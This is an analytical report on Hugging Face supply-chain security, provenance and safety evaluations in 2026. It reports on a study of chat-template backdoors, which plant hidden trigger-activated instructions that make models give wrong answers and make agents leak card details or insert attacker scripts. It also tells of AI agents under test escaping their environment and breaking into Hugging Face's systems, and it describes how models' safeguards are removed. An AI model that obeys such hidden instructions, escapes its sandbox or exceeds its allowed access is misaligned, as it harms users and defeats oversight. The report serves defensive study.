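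*Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two more flaws with the same cause. In one, the loader looked for a file that the check ignored. In the other, the library made two requests to the hub about 0.3 seconds apart and checked only the first response, so a publisher could add malicious code between them. Timing the change to target a chosen victim would be difficult, but a brief change to a popular repository could affect some downloads by chance. A similar mismatch had let damaged pickles past picklescan.

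Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March. Hugging Face fixed them in diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zafran published the details on 27 July, which gave users almost three months to upgrade first. Zafran also found a similar flaw in transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged.

### Hidden instructions in chat templates

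A language model receives a conversation as one text, so software has to mark which parts come from the user, the model and the developer. A chat template, a small program that the publisher supplies with the model, does this before every reply.

The first concern was that a template might run commands on the computer. In May 2024 a security notice disclosed a flaw that allowed this in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, and the library's developers fixed it by restricting what templates could do. But a restricted template can still add text to the conversation. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) showed how much an attacker could do just by adding text.

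The poisoned templates behave normally until the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase. The template then adds an instruction, hidden from the user, at the start of the text, where the developer's instructions normally go. In one test, the phrase was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B then answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia.

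The researchers tested 18 models on 500 factual questions under each condition, without changing any weights. On average, the models answered 90% correctly with a clean template and 15% when the poisoned one was triggered. Without the trigger, the poisoned template made almost no difference. Results were similar across the four programs the researchers used to run the models.

More capable models were not more resistant. Llama 3.1 70B answered 0.2% of the questions correctly after the trigger, compared with 19% for the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that are better at following instructions also follow hidden ones more faithfully, but they did not establish this as the cause. Exceptions included Qwen3 4B, which still answered 68% correctly.

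The attack is more dangerous when a model controls an agent. In all four trials that involved a checkout, a shopping agent sent invented card details to the researchers' server when the checkout form appeared, then completed the purchase as usual. It sent nothing in the three trials without a checkout. A coding agent added a link to the attacker's script whenever the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready". On AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, the hidden instruction succeeded in 61%, 69% and 19% of attempts with three different models.

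Defences against malicious text in emails or web pages do not cover instructions that the template adds. In another test, one such defence cut the attack success rate against one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate task.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned models to Hugging Face and later took them down. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag the models. The researchers had told the company about the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided that the problem was not a vulnerability in its system, but that it would consider the issue in future designs. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, replied that users were responsible for reviewing and trusting the models they download.

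Templates are readable text, so a downloader can compare the one in a GGUF file with the original publisher's, but many organisations change templates for harmless reasons. A hub could probably check templates more effectively, because the roughly 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A small team could review all of those once and then only new ones, although an attacker could try to disguise the added instruction.

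### The Malspark scan

Seventeen months after Fogel and colleagues contacted Hugging Face, a researcher found poisoned templates in real attacks. On 26 November 2026, the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). The models had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day. The counts for each model in the table come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

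| Account | Malicious models | Downloads | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows program hidden after the weights, and a template that makes the model print a command to start it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that tells AI agents to download and run a script |

A GGUF file's header records where each array begins and ends. Programs such as llama.cpp read only those parts and ignore anything after the last array, so an attacker can add a complete program there without affecting the model. Mir2k's hidden program could read passwords saved in a web browser, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam, according to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026).

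Loading the model did not start this program. The template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command, which the user had to run. Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and changed the templates only on the 26th, so anyone who checked one before then would have found nothing wrong.

Safetensors rules out this hiding place because the arrays must fill the file exactly, but it does not protect against a poisoned template. A Safetensors repository keeps the template in a separate text file that the Safetensors loader never opens, and a poisoned template is still valid text.

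Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the report explains that Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. The number of infected computers is unknown and probably much smaller than the number of downloads. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November received the hidden program without the template that would prompt them to start it. Those who downloaded one later still had to run the command on a Windows computer. The timdedid models could do harm only through an agent that had access to a command line and obeyed the instruction. Malspark could not recover the script the agent would have run, so its purpose is unknown.

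All five models were still online when Düzgün published the report on 27 November. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled them, and Cornelißen confirmed this the next day. Hugging Face therefore acted within about a day of publication and a week of the first upload. By then, the download count had reached 2,807. On 29 November, Ollama, another site for sharing models, still hosted a copy of one timdedid model, with 173 downloads.

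The scan found only five malicious repositories, which is reassuring for most users, but it could count only attacks that its software recognised. Cornelißen points out that Hugging Face's antivirus check covers only files smaller than two gigabytes. Many language models are larger, so that check would have been a poor substitute for the scan.

### The break-in of July 2026

AI agents carried out the most serious attack on Hugging Face that year, without using a malicious model. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking tasks, and had deliberately made them less likely to refuse such requests. *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face* (Cardiet, 2026) reports that the models escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the official timeline reproduced in Hatagale's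 *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. Hugging Face disclosed it in mid-July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified them as its own.

Untrusted files played a part in the break-in. Mascellino reports that the agents exploited the software that processes datasets on Hugging Face's servers. Safetensors and PyTorch's restricted loader would not have stopped this, because they protect people who open a model. Zafran saw the same weakness in the break-in and the diffusers flaws, with software treating a repository's contents as passive data when they could lead to running code.

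An intruder inside Hugging Face could in principle have altered models that millions of people use. The company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Publishers' signatures would have let downloaders check for tampering themselves, but few models were signed.

### Did the reforms only move the attacks?

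One interpretation of these cases is that attackers went around the new defences. The agent in JFrog's report is the clearest example. Its pickles would have failed against a current version of PyTorch, and its second model had no weights. The mining campaign also succeeded without pickle, and by October 2026 it had earned its operator more than anyone is known to have made from a malicious pickle.

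The other interpretation is that the reforms closed the easiest route and left attackers dependent on users' consent or on deceiving them. In 2021, loading a stranger's model was enough to run the stranger's code, but by 2026 users with current software usually had to take a further step. In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter became one of the most popular repositories on Hugging Face, with more than 200,000 downloads. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that victims had to run a script from the repository. Claw Times reports that most of the 667 accounts that liked the repository looked automatically generated, and that someone may have inflated the download count.

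Deceptions like this would probably have reached Hugging Face even if model formats had not changed. In December attackers used 3,501 Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts, to advertise fake cheats for computer games, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). They did the same in 1,559 GitHub repositories, where changes to model formats can hardly have influenced them.

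Attackers also still use pickle. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a malicious pickle, posing as a Qwen2 model, that stayed on Hugging Face for three days in March 2026 and was downloaded 108 times. None of the scanners that had finished checking it raised a warning.

Nobody has comparable counts of attacks before and after the reforms, so it is impossible to say how many attackers changed methods and how many gave up. On balance, the cases fit the second interpretation better, because nearly all the attacks found in circulation in 2026 needed the victim's help. But consent is weaker protection than it sounds, because users have been asked to set `trust_remote_code` even for reputable models such as DeepSeek-R1, which teaches them to agree without reading the code. For a time, the flaws in transformers and diffusers also let code run whatever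 the user chose.

A user who keeps their software updated, chooses Safetensors and leaves `trust_remote_code` off takes a much smaller risk with a stranger's model than a PyTorch user did in 2021. If they connect that model to an agent that can run commands, however, a hidden instruction can do much of what a malicious pickle used to do, and no weight format can prevent it.

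## Will publishers adopt provenance checks voluntarily?

Several attackers in 2026 passed off their files as versions of well-known models such as Qwen2 and Llama. A provenance record, which states where a model came from, could help downloaders recognise such fakes. Publishers can already write these records by hand, but few do. Sites that distribute ordinary software have had more success by building similar records into the upload process, although few downloaders check them.

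### Parent, training and publication

Suppose a small company fine-tunes a Qwen model to answer customers' questions. The new model's provenance record could name the Qwen model as its parent, describe the training conversations and settings, or identify the automated system that uploaded the files. These claims differ in who can make them and whether an outsider can check them.

| Claim | Who can record it | Cost | Can an outsider check it? |
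|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | The publisher, the training software, or anyone who compares the weights | One line of text, or a partial download of both models | Often, if both models' weights are public |
| Data and training process | Only whoever trained the model | Careful records throughout training | Rarely, beyond checking who signed the record |
| System that published the files | The upload system and the hub | Some setup, then almost nothing | Yes, if the record is signed |

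The word "parent" also needs a definition. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, defines a model as derived from another if its publisher further trained the other model's weights, quantized them or merged them with others. Using the same architecture or code does not count. The people who catalogued the study's models by hand were given this definition.

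### The parent field on Hugging Face

A model card on Hugging Face can include a field called `base_model`, which names the parent model. The field is optional and Hugging Face does not verify it, according to *modelDNA* (2026), which introduces a tool for testing a model's ancestry. Publishers enter the name themselves unless their training software fills it in.

*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found usable information about the parent model in 25.8%. Few of the rest can be models without a parent, because the paper classifies 99.6% of the site's models as fine-tuned. Publishers of popular models did better, but the information was still missing for 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth, compared with more than 88% of the bottom 40% by downloads. Hugging Face once organised volunteers to propose the missing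 entries by hand.

Some publishers name the parent elsewhere on the card. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 test cases from a dataset that omitted the parent field but kept the card text. A simple program listed every model name in the text, and the correct parent was on the list in just over half the cases. All these models had a known parent, so the share for the whole hub is probably lower.

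Records written by software are more complete. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) looked first at `_name_or_path`, a configuration field that the transformers library has often filled in when saving a model, and used the model card only if that field was missing or incomplete. The two sources gave a possible parent for 93.46% of the language models in the study. That figure is an upper limit on the share with useful records, because the researchers still had to filter the results, and the field can contain values such as the name of a folder on the publisher's own computer.

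There is less evidence about false entries than about missing ones. Lan and colleagues give no error rate, but they report that publishers often copy the information from other repositories or edit it in ways that hide the true parent.

### Testing ancestry from the weights

A downloader can check a publisher's claim about a model's parent by comparing the two models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent's weights only slightly, whereas models trained separately have unrelated weights because training normally starts from random numbers.

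Suppose a test reads four weights from the same positions in three models:

| Model | Sampled weights |
|---|---|
| Possible parent | 0.31, −0.12, 0.07, 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.31, −0.11, 0.07, 0.54 |
| Separately trained model | −0.20, 0.43, 0.16, −0.08 |

The first two rows are too similar for coincidence. A real test compares far more numbers but does not need the whole model. For a model with seven billion weights, the modelDNA tool reads roughly 100 to 300 megabytes, or about 1 to 2% of a typical file. A fixed rule determines which positions it reads, so it always compares corresponding weights. At least ten papers published between 2024 and 2026 describe signs of ancestry that survive changes such as further training, merging or quantization.

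modelDNA treats a false accusation as worse than a missed match. If someone compares a new model with 1,000 possible parents and each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match, the search will produce one false match on average. Similar weights also don't show which model came first, so the tester needs upload dates or other evidence.

When the weights are not available, a tester can compare the models' answers instead. Similar answers are weaker evidence of descent, because a developer can train a new model on another model's answers without using its weights.

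A hub may want to compare weights to save disk space. Lan and colleagues designed their system for this purpose, and by storing only the differences between similar models, it reduced storage for 2,890 sampled models by 70.5%. Hugging Face stored more than 76 million gigabytes of models and datasets by the end of 2025. Better speed helped Safetensors spread among people who did not care about security, and lower storage costs could help ancestry tests spread in the same way. The system would not always match one whole model to another, because it pairs individual arrays, and the closest matches for successive arrays are often in different models.

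### Bills of materials and training records

Companies that buy software increasingly use a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a program's components and their licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats, now have fields for AI models and their datasets.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much of this information Hugging Face's publishers already provide. They ran a free tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each to build a CycloneDX file from each model's repository. Because the publishers did not write these files, the results show what the tool could collect, not how many publishers have adopted bills of materials.

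| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Link to source code | 58.70% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Description with real content | 0.22% |

The tool also gives each file a score out of 100. For each of five categories, it multiplies the share of fields present by the category's maximum number of points:

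| Category | Average share present | Maximum points | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 100% | 20 | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 40% | 20 | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 81.75% | 20 | 16.4 |
| Model card | 19.51% | 30 | 5.9 |
| External links | 68.02% | 10 | 6.8 |

These add up to about 57 points. The tool then deducts points for missing important fields, which leaves an average of 54.31. This average overstates what publishers provide, because the tool fills in the required fields itself, including a serial number for the file. On the other hand, the tool found no intended use or evaluation metric for any of the 97,940 models. Many model cards include such information, so the tool probably failed to detect it.

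A list of datasets on a model card is also an unverified claim by the publisher. An attestation, a signed statement about how someone produced a file, can provide stronger evidence. SLSA, a framework for securing software production, sets out what an attestation should contain for ordinary programs, and researchers have applied the idea to model training. AIBoMGen, for example, records the datasets, settings and computing environment while a model trains, then signs the record together with hashes of the resulting files. Laminator and Atlas use special hardware features to make it harder for the publisher to falsify the record. There seem to be no figures for how many publishers use these systems.

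Even with a valid training record, downloaders must take a great deal on trust. A hash identifies a dataset but does not show what it contains, and the record may begin with a parent model whose training nobody recorded.

An outsider can check ordinary software by trying to rebuild it from its source and comparing the result with the published file. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried this for 34,005 packages from four sites. Depending on the site, 62% to 83% of the attempts finished. Among packages without provenance, 53% to 87% of the completed rebuilds matched the published file, apart from harmless differences. The equivalent check for a large model is to train it again, which would cost about as much as the first training and would rarely produce identical weights.

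### Trusted Publishers

Many software developers publish through an automated system such as GitHub Actions, which builds a program and uploads it. The system used to need a stored token, and anyone who stole it could upload files in the developer's name. With trusted publishing, the developer instead tells the hosting site which workflow may publish. At each upload, GitHub confirms which workflow is running, and the site issues a temporary credential.

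PyPI, the main site for Python software, introduced this method in April 2023. npm, the equivalent site for JavaScript, followed in July 2025, and Hugging Face in June 2026. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026) compares the feature to those on npm and PyPI, but it describes only a safer way to log in and does not mention an attestation that downloaders could check.

npm and PyPI can also publish a signed record of an upload. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, distinguishes SLSA build provenance, which identifies the source code, its exact version and the workflow that built the file, from PyPI's usual attestation, which records the trusted publisher that uploaded it. Either would reveal less about a model than about a program. A GitHub workflow can build a small program from start to finish, but most large models train for days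 or weeks on separate machines, so the workflow's record might cover only the final upload.

### Adoption on software sites

npm first offered provenance in April 2023. According to GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023), publishers who built their packages on GitHub Actions had to add `--provenance` to their publishing command. Since July 2025, npm has created the record automatically for those who use trusted publishing.

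When PyPI announced attestations in November 2024, it made them automatic for projects that used trusted publishing and its standard GitHub upload tool. At the time, 20 of the 360 most popular packages had one, according to *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. Over the following year, 17% of all uploads had attestations, and a little more than 20% came through trusted publishers (PyPI, 2025). Most publishers who had switched to trusted publishing therefore produced attestations too, generally without extra work.

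Most packages still have no such record. Solarin and colleagues found provenance for the latest release of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby). *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports much higher figures, 43% on npm and 40% on PyPI, but it covers only packages with at least four releases since April 2024 and counts a package as having provenance if a single release has it. Active projects have evidently adopted provenance more often than the many packages that nobody updates.

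Two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, spread because package registries required it. PyPI has done so since 1 January 2024. npm took longer to restrict weaker ways of publishing. GitHub, which runs npm, wrote in *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* that it had meant to let trusted publishing "grow organically". Then, in September 2025, a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud spread through stolen maintainer accounts, and GitHub removed more than 500 infected packages. In response, it planned to require two-factor login for publishing from a developer's own computer and to limit how long tokens last. Tokens that bypass two-factor login still worked a year later. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending direct publication with them.

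The figures below count different things, but the gaps between them are large.

| Measure | What publishers have to do | Share with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parent field on Hugging Face | Fill it in if they wish | 25.8% of repositories, March 2026 |
| Provenance on four software sites | Set up automated publishing if they wish | 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, May 2026 |
| PyPI attestations | Usually nothing, after setting up trusted publishing | 17% of uploads, 2025 |
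| Phishing-resistant two-factor login on PyPI | Choose it over weaker kinds | More than 52% of active users, 2025 |
| Signatures on Maven Central | Sign every file | 99% of sampled packages, September 2026 |

### Three predictions from the pickle record

Publishers of old models rarely switched to Safetensors on their own, and they ignored most of the converted files a bot offered them. Publishers of new models switched in large numbers after the transformers library made Safetensors its default save format. This suggests that provenance records will spread if software creates them at upload, while records typed by hand will stay rare. The history of signing suggests that few people will check either kind until a loader or a corporate buyer requires it.

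PyPI's attestations support the prediction about automatic records, but publishers first had to set up trusted publishing, and about four fifths of uploads in 2025 came from publishers who had not. Hugging Face could avoid this step by signing every upload itself, as in Kaggle's prototype. Such records would be the easiest to spread but would contain the least information, because Hugging Face could include only what it knows, such as the account and the time.

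Libraries could automatically create informative records of a fine-tuned model's parent, because they already have the parent's name when they load it for fine-tuning. If transformers and similar libraries wrote a verified identifier for the parent into each new model, most new fine-tuned models would probably have one within a year or two, judging by how quickly new models moved to Safetensors.

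Hand-written records are mostly sparse, as the pickle history would suggest. The exception is the licence, which publishers declared for nearly three quarters of the models in Erfan and colleagues' study. Hugging Face's form for creating a repository includes a menu of licences, and downloaders need a licence before they can safely use a model at work. A similar menu for selecting the parent model might therefore achieve more than another appeal to volunteers, though people could still choose the wrong one.

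pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, provides a test of what happens when software checks provenance. Since November 2025 it has had an optional rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned it on, a tiny fraction of JavaScript projects.

The rule blocked the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most downloaded packages. Fourteen of these failures came from one harmless release, a security fix that its maintainers had published by hand. Of the repositories using the rule, 994 had made an exception for that release. In 2025 and 2026, some developers similarly turned off PyTorch's restricted loader to keep their programs working.

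The benefits were modest too. In a survey of attacks, only 17.5% of the npm packages had earlier evidence for the rule to compare. Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks involving 41 malicious releases. The rule flagged 17 of the releases, but the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence of their own. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41.

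Provenance checks therefore seem to need enforcement to stop many attacks, but enforcement alone is not enough. A provenance record also doesn't show whether the workflow it names was under its owner's control. *OIDC Provenance Didn’t Save TanStack or Red Hat*, a post by the security vendor getcommit.dev, describes a May 2026 attack that published 84 malicious versions of JavaScript packages, all with valid attestations.

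Provenance can still be useful when nobody checks it in advance. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that after attackers compromised Ultralytics' Python package, investigators used its attestations to work out what had happened. A hub could similarly use parent records to find every model descended from one with a newly discovered fault.

Adoption figures can also make provenance look more effective than it is. Solarin and colleagues could verify far more packages with provenance than without it, but they did almost as well on those same packages when they ignored the provenance and searched for the source code by other means. The provenance records added at most 3.6 percentage points to the verification rate, and on RubyGems the result was slightly worse with them. The projects that adopted provenance were already better organised. The first model publishers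 to adopt it will probably be the careful ones too, while attackers and careless publishers go without.

### Objections from publishers

Companies may regard their training data and methods as trade secrets. A provenance record can include a hash of a dataset instead of the data, so that an auditor who later sees the data under a confidentiality agreement can confirm that it is the same. But an ordinary downloader learns nothing from the hash. Trade secrecy is therefore a strong objection to publishing detailed training records, but it gives companies little reason to withhold the name of the system that uploaded the files. A company might also prefer not to admit that it built on a competitor's model, but if it publishes the weights, other people can test for that.

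Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a publisher who lists a dataset containing copyrighted books gives the copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. Erfan and colleagues point out that missing licence and dataset information creates legal risks for people who reuse a model. Those risks give corporate buyers a reason to demand records, but they don't motivate publishers to volunteer them. Publishers with the most questionable data have the strongest motive to withhold details, so voluntary disclosure will probably fail where downloaders most need it.

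Some publishers want to remain anonymous, including many of the hobbyists who share image models under screen names. Most provenance records would not expose them. An ancestry test needs only the weights, and a trusted publisher's certificate names a code repository and a workflow rather than a person. Publishers can build a reputation under a pseudonym, and a record can show that a new model came from the same source as earlier ones. But a company has no one to hold responsible if the publisher is anonymous, so it may reasonably decline the model even if the record is valid.

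Adoption also takes more work for some publishers than for others. In *Publishing securely on npm*, the OpenJS Foundation objected that maintainers had to set up trusted publishing separately for each package, and many maintain hundreds. Small mistakes, such as a wrong capital letter, could break the provenance record without a clear warning. The foundation did not consider the method ready for critical projects. By contrast, Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) told Python publishers who already used trusted publishing that they probably would not "have to change a single thing" to produce attestations.

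Both accounts are credible, because the effort is in the initial setup. A small team that trains a model on rented machines and uploads it from a laptop may have no automated workflow to register. Requiring one would burden that team more, relative to its size, than it would burden Google or Meta. The hub and the training library could record the account and the parent model without any extra work from the team. Detailed training records could be left to publishers whose customers will pay for them.

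## Will publishers adopt safety evaluations voluntarily?

Safety evaluations test whether a model can do, or tends to do, harmful things, such as helping someone write malware. A provenance record can't show this, even if it establishes that the model descends from Qwen. A few large developers publish detailed safety evaluations of their open-weight models. Most publishers have less reason to do so than they had to adopt Safetensors, because testing takes effort, has few benefits of its own and may produce a result they would rather hide.

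### A file format and a test

In a simple safety evaluation, a tester sends a model a few hundred requests that it should refuse and calculates the percentage it refuses. A model that refuses may still contain dangerous knowledge, so testers also measure that knowledge, for instance by asking the model to find the mistake in a laboratory procedure.

| | Saving a model as Safetensors | Running and publishing a safety evaluation |
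|---|---|---|
| Cost to the publisher | Almost none, because the library does it | Computing time, and expert work for the most serious risks |
| Private benefit | Faster loading | Little, unless customers or regulators ask for results |
| Can a machine check it? | Yes, the loader rejects an invalid file | Software can confirm that a test ran, but not that it was the right test |
| Do experts agree on what passing means? | Yes, the specification settles it | No |
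| Can the result hurt the publisher? | No | Yes |
| Does it survive fine-tuning? | Yes, if the software saves the new model in the same format | No, someone has to test the new model |

Better documentation may bring publishers more downloads. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, tested this on 42 popular Hugging Face models with little or no documentation. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed model card for each, which took 40 minutes on average. Downloads then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. But the new cards were general descriptions of the models, so the experiment does not show that safety results attract users.

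Developers describe weak incentives to run evaluations and report the results. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) conducted ten interviews with people from companies and non-profits that build models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that firms had stopped reporting environmental impacts because "companies don't want to make themselves look bad".

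Testers also get different results for the same model. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 published test results of all kinds. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. One likely reason is that testers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow in the model's answers. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

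The largest difference between a safe file format and a safety test is that fine-tuning can invalidate the test's result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Deliberately removing them may take only a few dozen training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The best defences that outside testers have examined withstood several hundred steps. Some models have resisted thousands, but an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A company that fine-tunes a tested model to answer customers' questions therefore cannot rely on the original result.

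### What model cards contain

Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 Hugging Face repositories as of 1 October 2022. Fewer than half had a model card, but the 32,111 that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They used keywords to identify the sections in each card.

| Section | All model cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
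| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The evaluation sections mostly described how well a model performed its task, so the share of model cards with a safety test was presumably lower than 15.4%.

As with Safetensors, publishers rarely wrote about emissions unless their software did it for them. Only 639 cards had an environmental section, and in 542 of those the text came from AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that train a model and write part of its card. A training tool could also run a short safety test, although its developers would first have to decide which answers count as harmful.

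By 2025, publishers of well-known models were writing fuller model cards. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found performance measures on more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards. Many cards also mentioned safety evaluation, but rarely in depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026 and found safety-specific fields for 376 of them (75.2%).

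That figure is weak evidence of testing, because the researchers searched for keywords. Safety sections often gave only a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without a method or a result. The amount of safety content in a card depended mainly on the model's developer, and downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

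Liang and colleagues, by contrast, found much more complete model cards among the most popular models. Both findings are plausible because popularity separates maintained models from neglected ones across the whole hub, but makes little difference among 500 models that are all popular.

### What large developers test

In 2025, Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers had released with their models, both open and closed, and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. The study covered seven subjects, including bias, harmful content and privacy, but not risks such as biological weapons. A report scored 0 on a subject it did not mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test.

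Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The comparison favours outsiders because the researchers searched specifically for outside studies of these subjects, but counted developers' reports even if they didn't cover these subjects. The trend within companies is more informative. Meta published detailed bias tests with its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but only vague mentions with its most recent release in the study. Reports from Google and Anthropic showed similar declines. The overall average for newly released models fluctuated, rising from 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 to 0.66 in the third.

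Casper and colleagues examined what developers of open-weight models report about the risks specific to such models, using the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten organisations. Six of the ten reports at least briefly described filtering or choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI, for its gpt-oss models, reported fine-tuning a model for harmful purposes before release to see how dangerous it could become. The other nine may have run such tests without publishing them. But downloaders and governments need these results most, because a refusal rate measured on the original model means little if anyone can remove the refusals.

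OpenAI's result shows how hard it is to decide what counts as passing a safety evaluation. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI performed about as well. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, comparable models were already available, so holding it back would have denied little to a determined attacker. But each publisher in turn could use this argument to justify releasing a model slightly more dangerous than the last.

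### Models with their safeguards removed

Many people modify models and upload the results, but no one seems to have counted how many of them run safety tests. Some publish test results, though not to reassure people that the models are safe.

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026). All three tags mean that someone has removed the model's safeguards. Abliteration builds on a 2024 discovery by Andrew Arditi and colleagues that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Heretic is a tool for removing safeguards.

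The publisher Audnai advertised a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another publisher, dealignai, reported that its version had produced working ransomware in tests. For these publishers, a low refusal rate is a selling point. If Hugging Face displayed every model's refusal rate, people could therefore use the rates to find unrestricted models as well as to avoid them.

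Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September and found that it wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In another test, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its restrictions. The first test measured the model's ability and the second its willingness, which is mainly what abliteration changes.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing safeguards merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Such a model has legitimate uses. For example, a security tester may need one that will discuss attacks. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, acknowledged that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but distinguished this from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

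### Scores on the model page

Since February 2026, Hugging Face has collected test scores on model pages and leaderboards. Its post *Community Evals* (2026) explains that anyone can propose a score for any model, and that the score appears with a "community" label without the publisher's approval. This avoids the problem with the Safetensors converter, whose requests most publishers left unanswered. However, publishers can close a proposed score and hide the result, and they are most likely to do so when the result is embarrassing.

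The examples in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the help page for this system, are all capability tests. MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE consist of difficult exam questions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. Anyone can prepare a new benchmark, but Hugging Face has to add it to an approved list. The design allows the company to approve a safety benchmark.

A score can also carry a "verified" badge, which means the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with a program called Inspect AI. The badge makes a score harder to fake, but it does not show that the benchmark measures anything important or that the model would do as well with different settings.

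Outsiders can test an open-weight model without permission, and governments have begun to do so. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that such institutes also set risk thresholds and document how to test for them, and that developers release weights openly only after showing that release is safe enough. Testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones because, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, nobody can recall downloaded weights.

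### Hugging Face as gatekeeper

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Whether an abliterated model breaks that rule depends on what "designed" means. In early October 2026 the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher, Audnai, had labelled "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up other models with similar descriptions and did not answer Stokel-Walker's question about the difference. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms, the policy also lets Hugging Face restrict models case by case but does not define the criteria.

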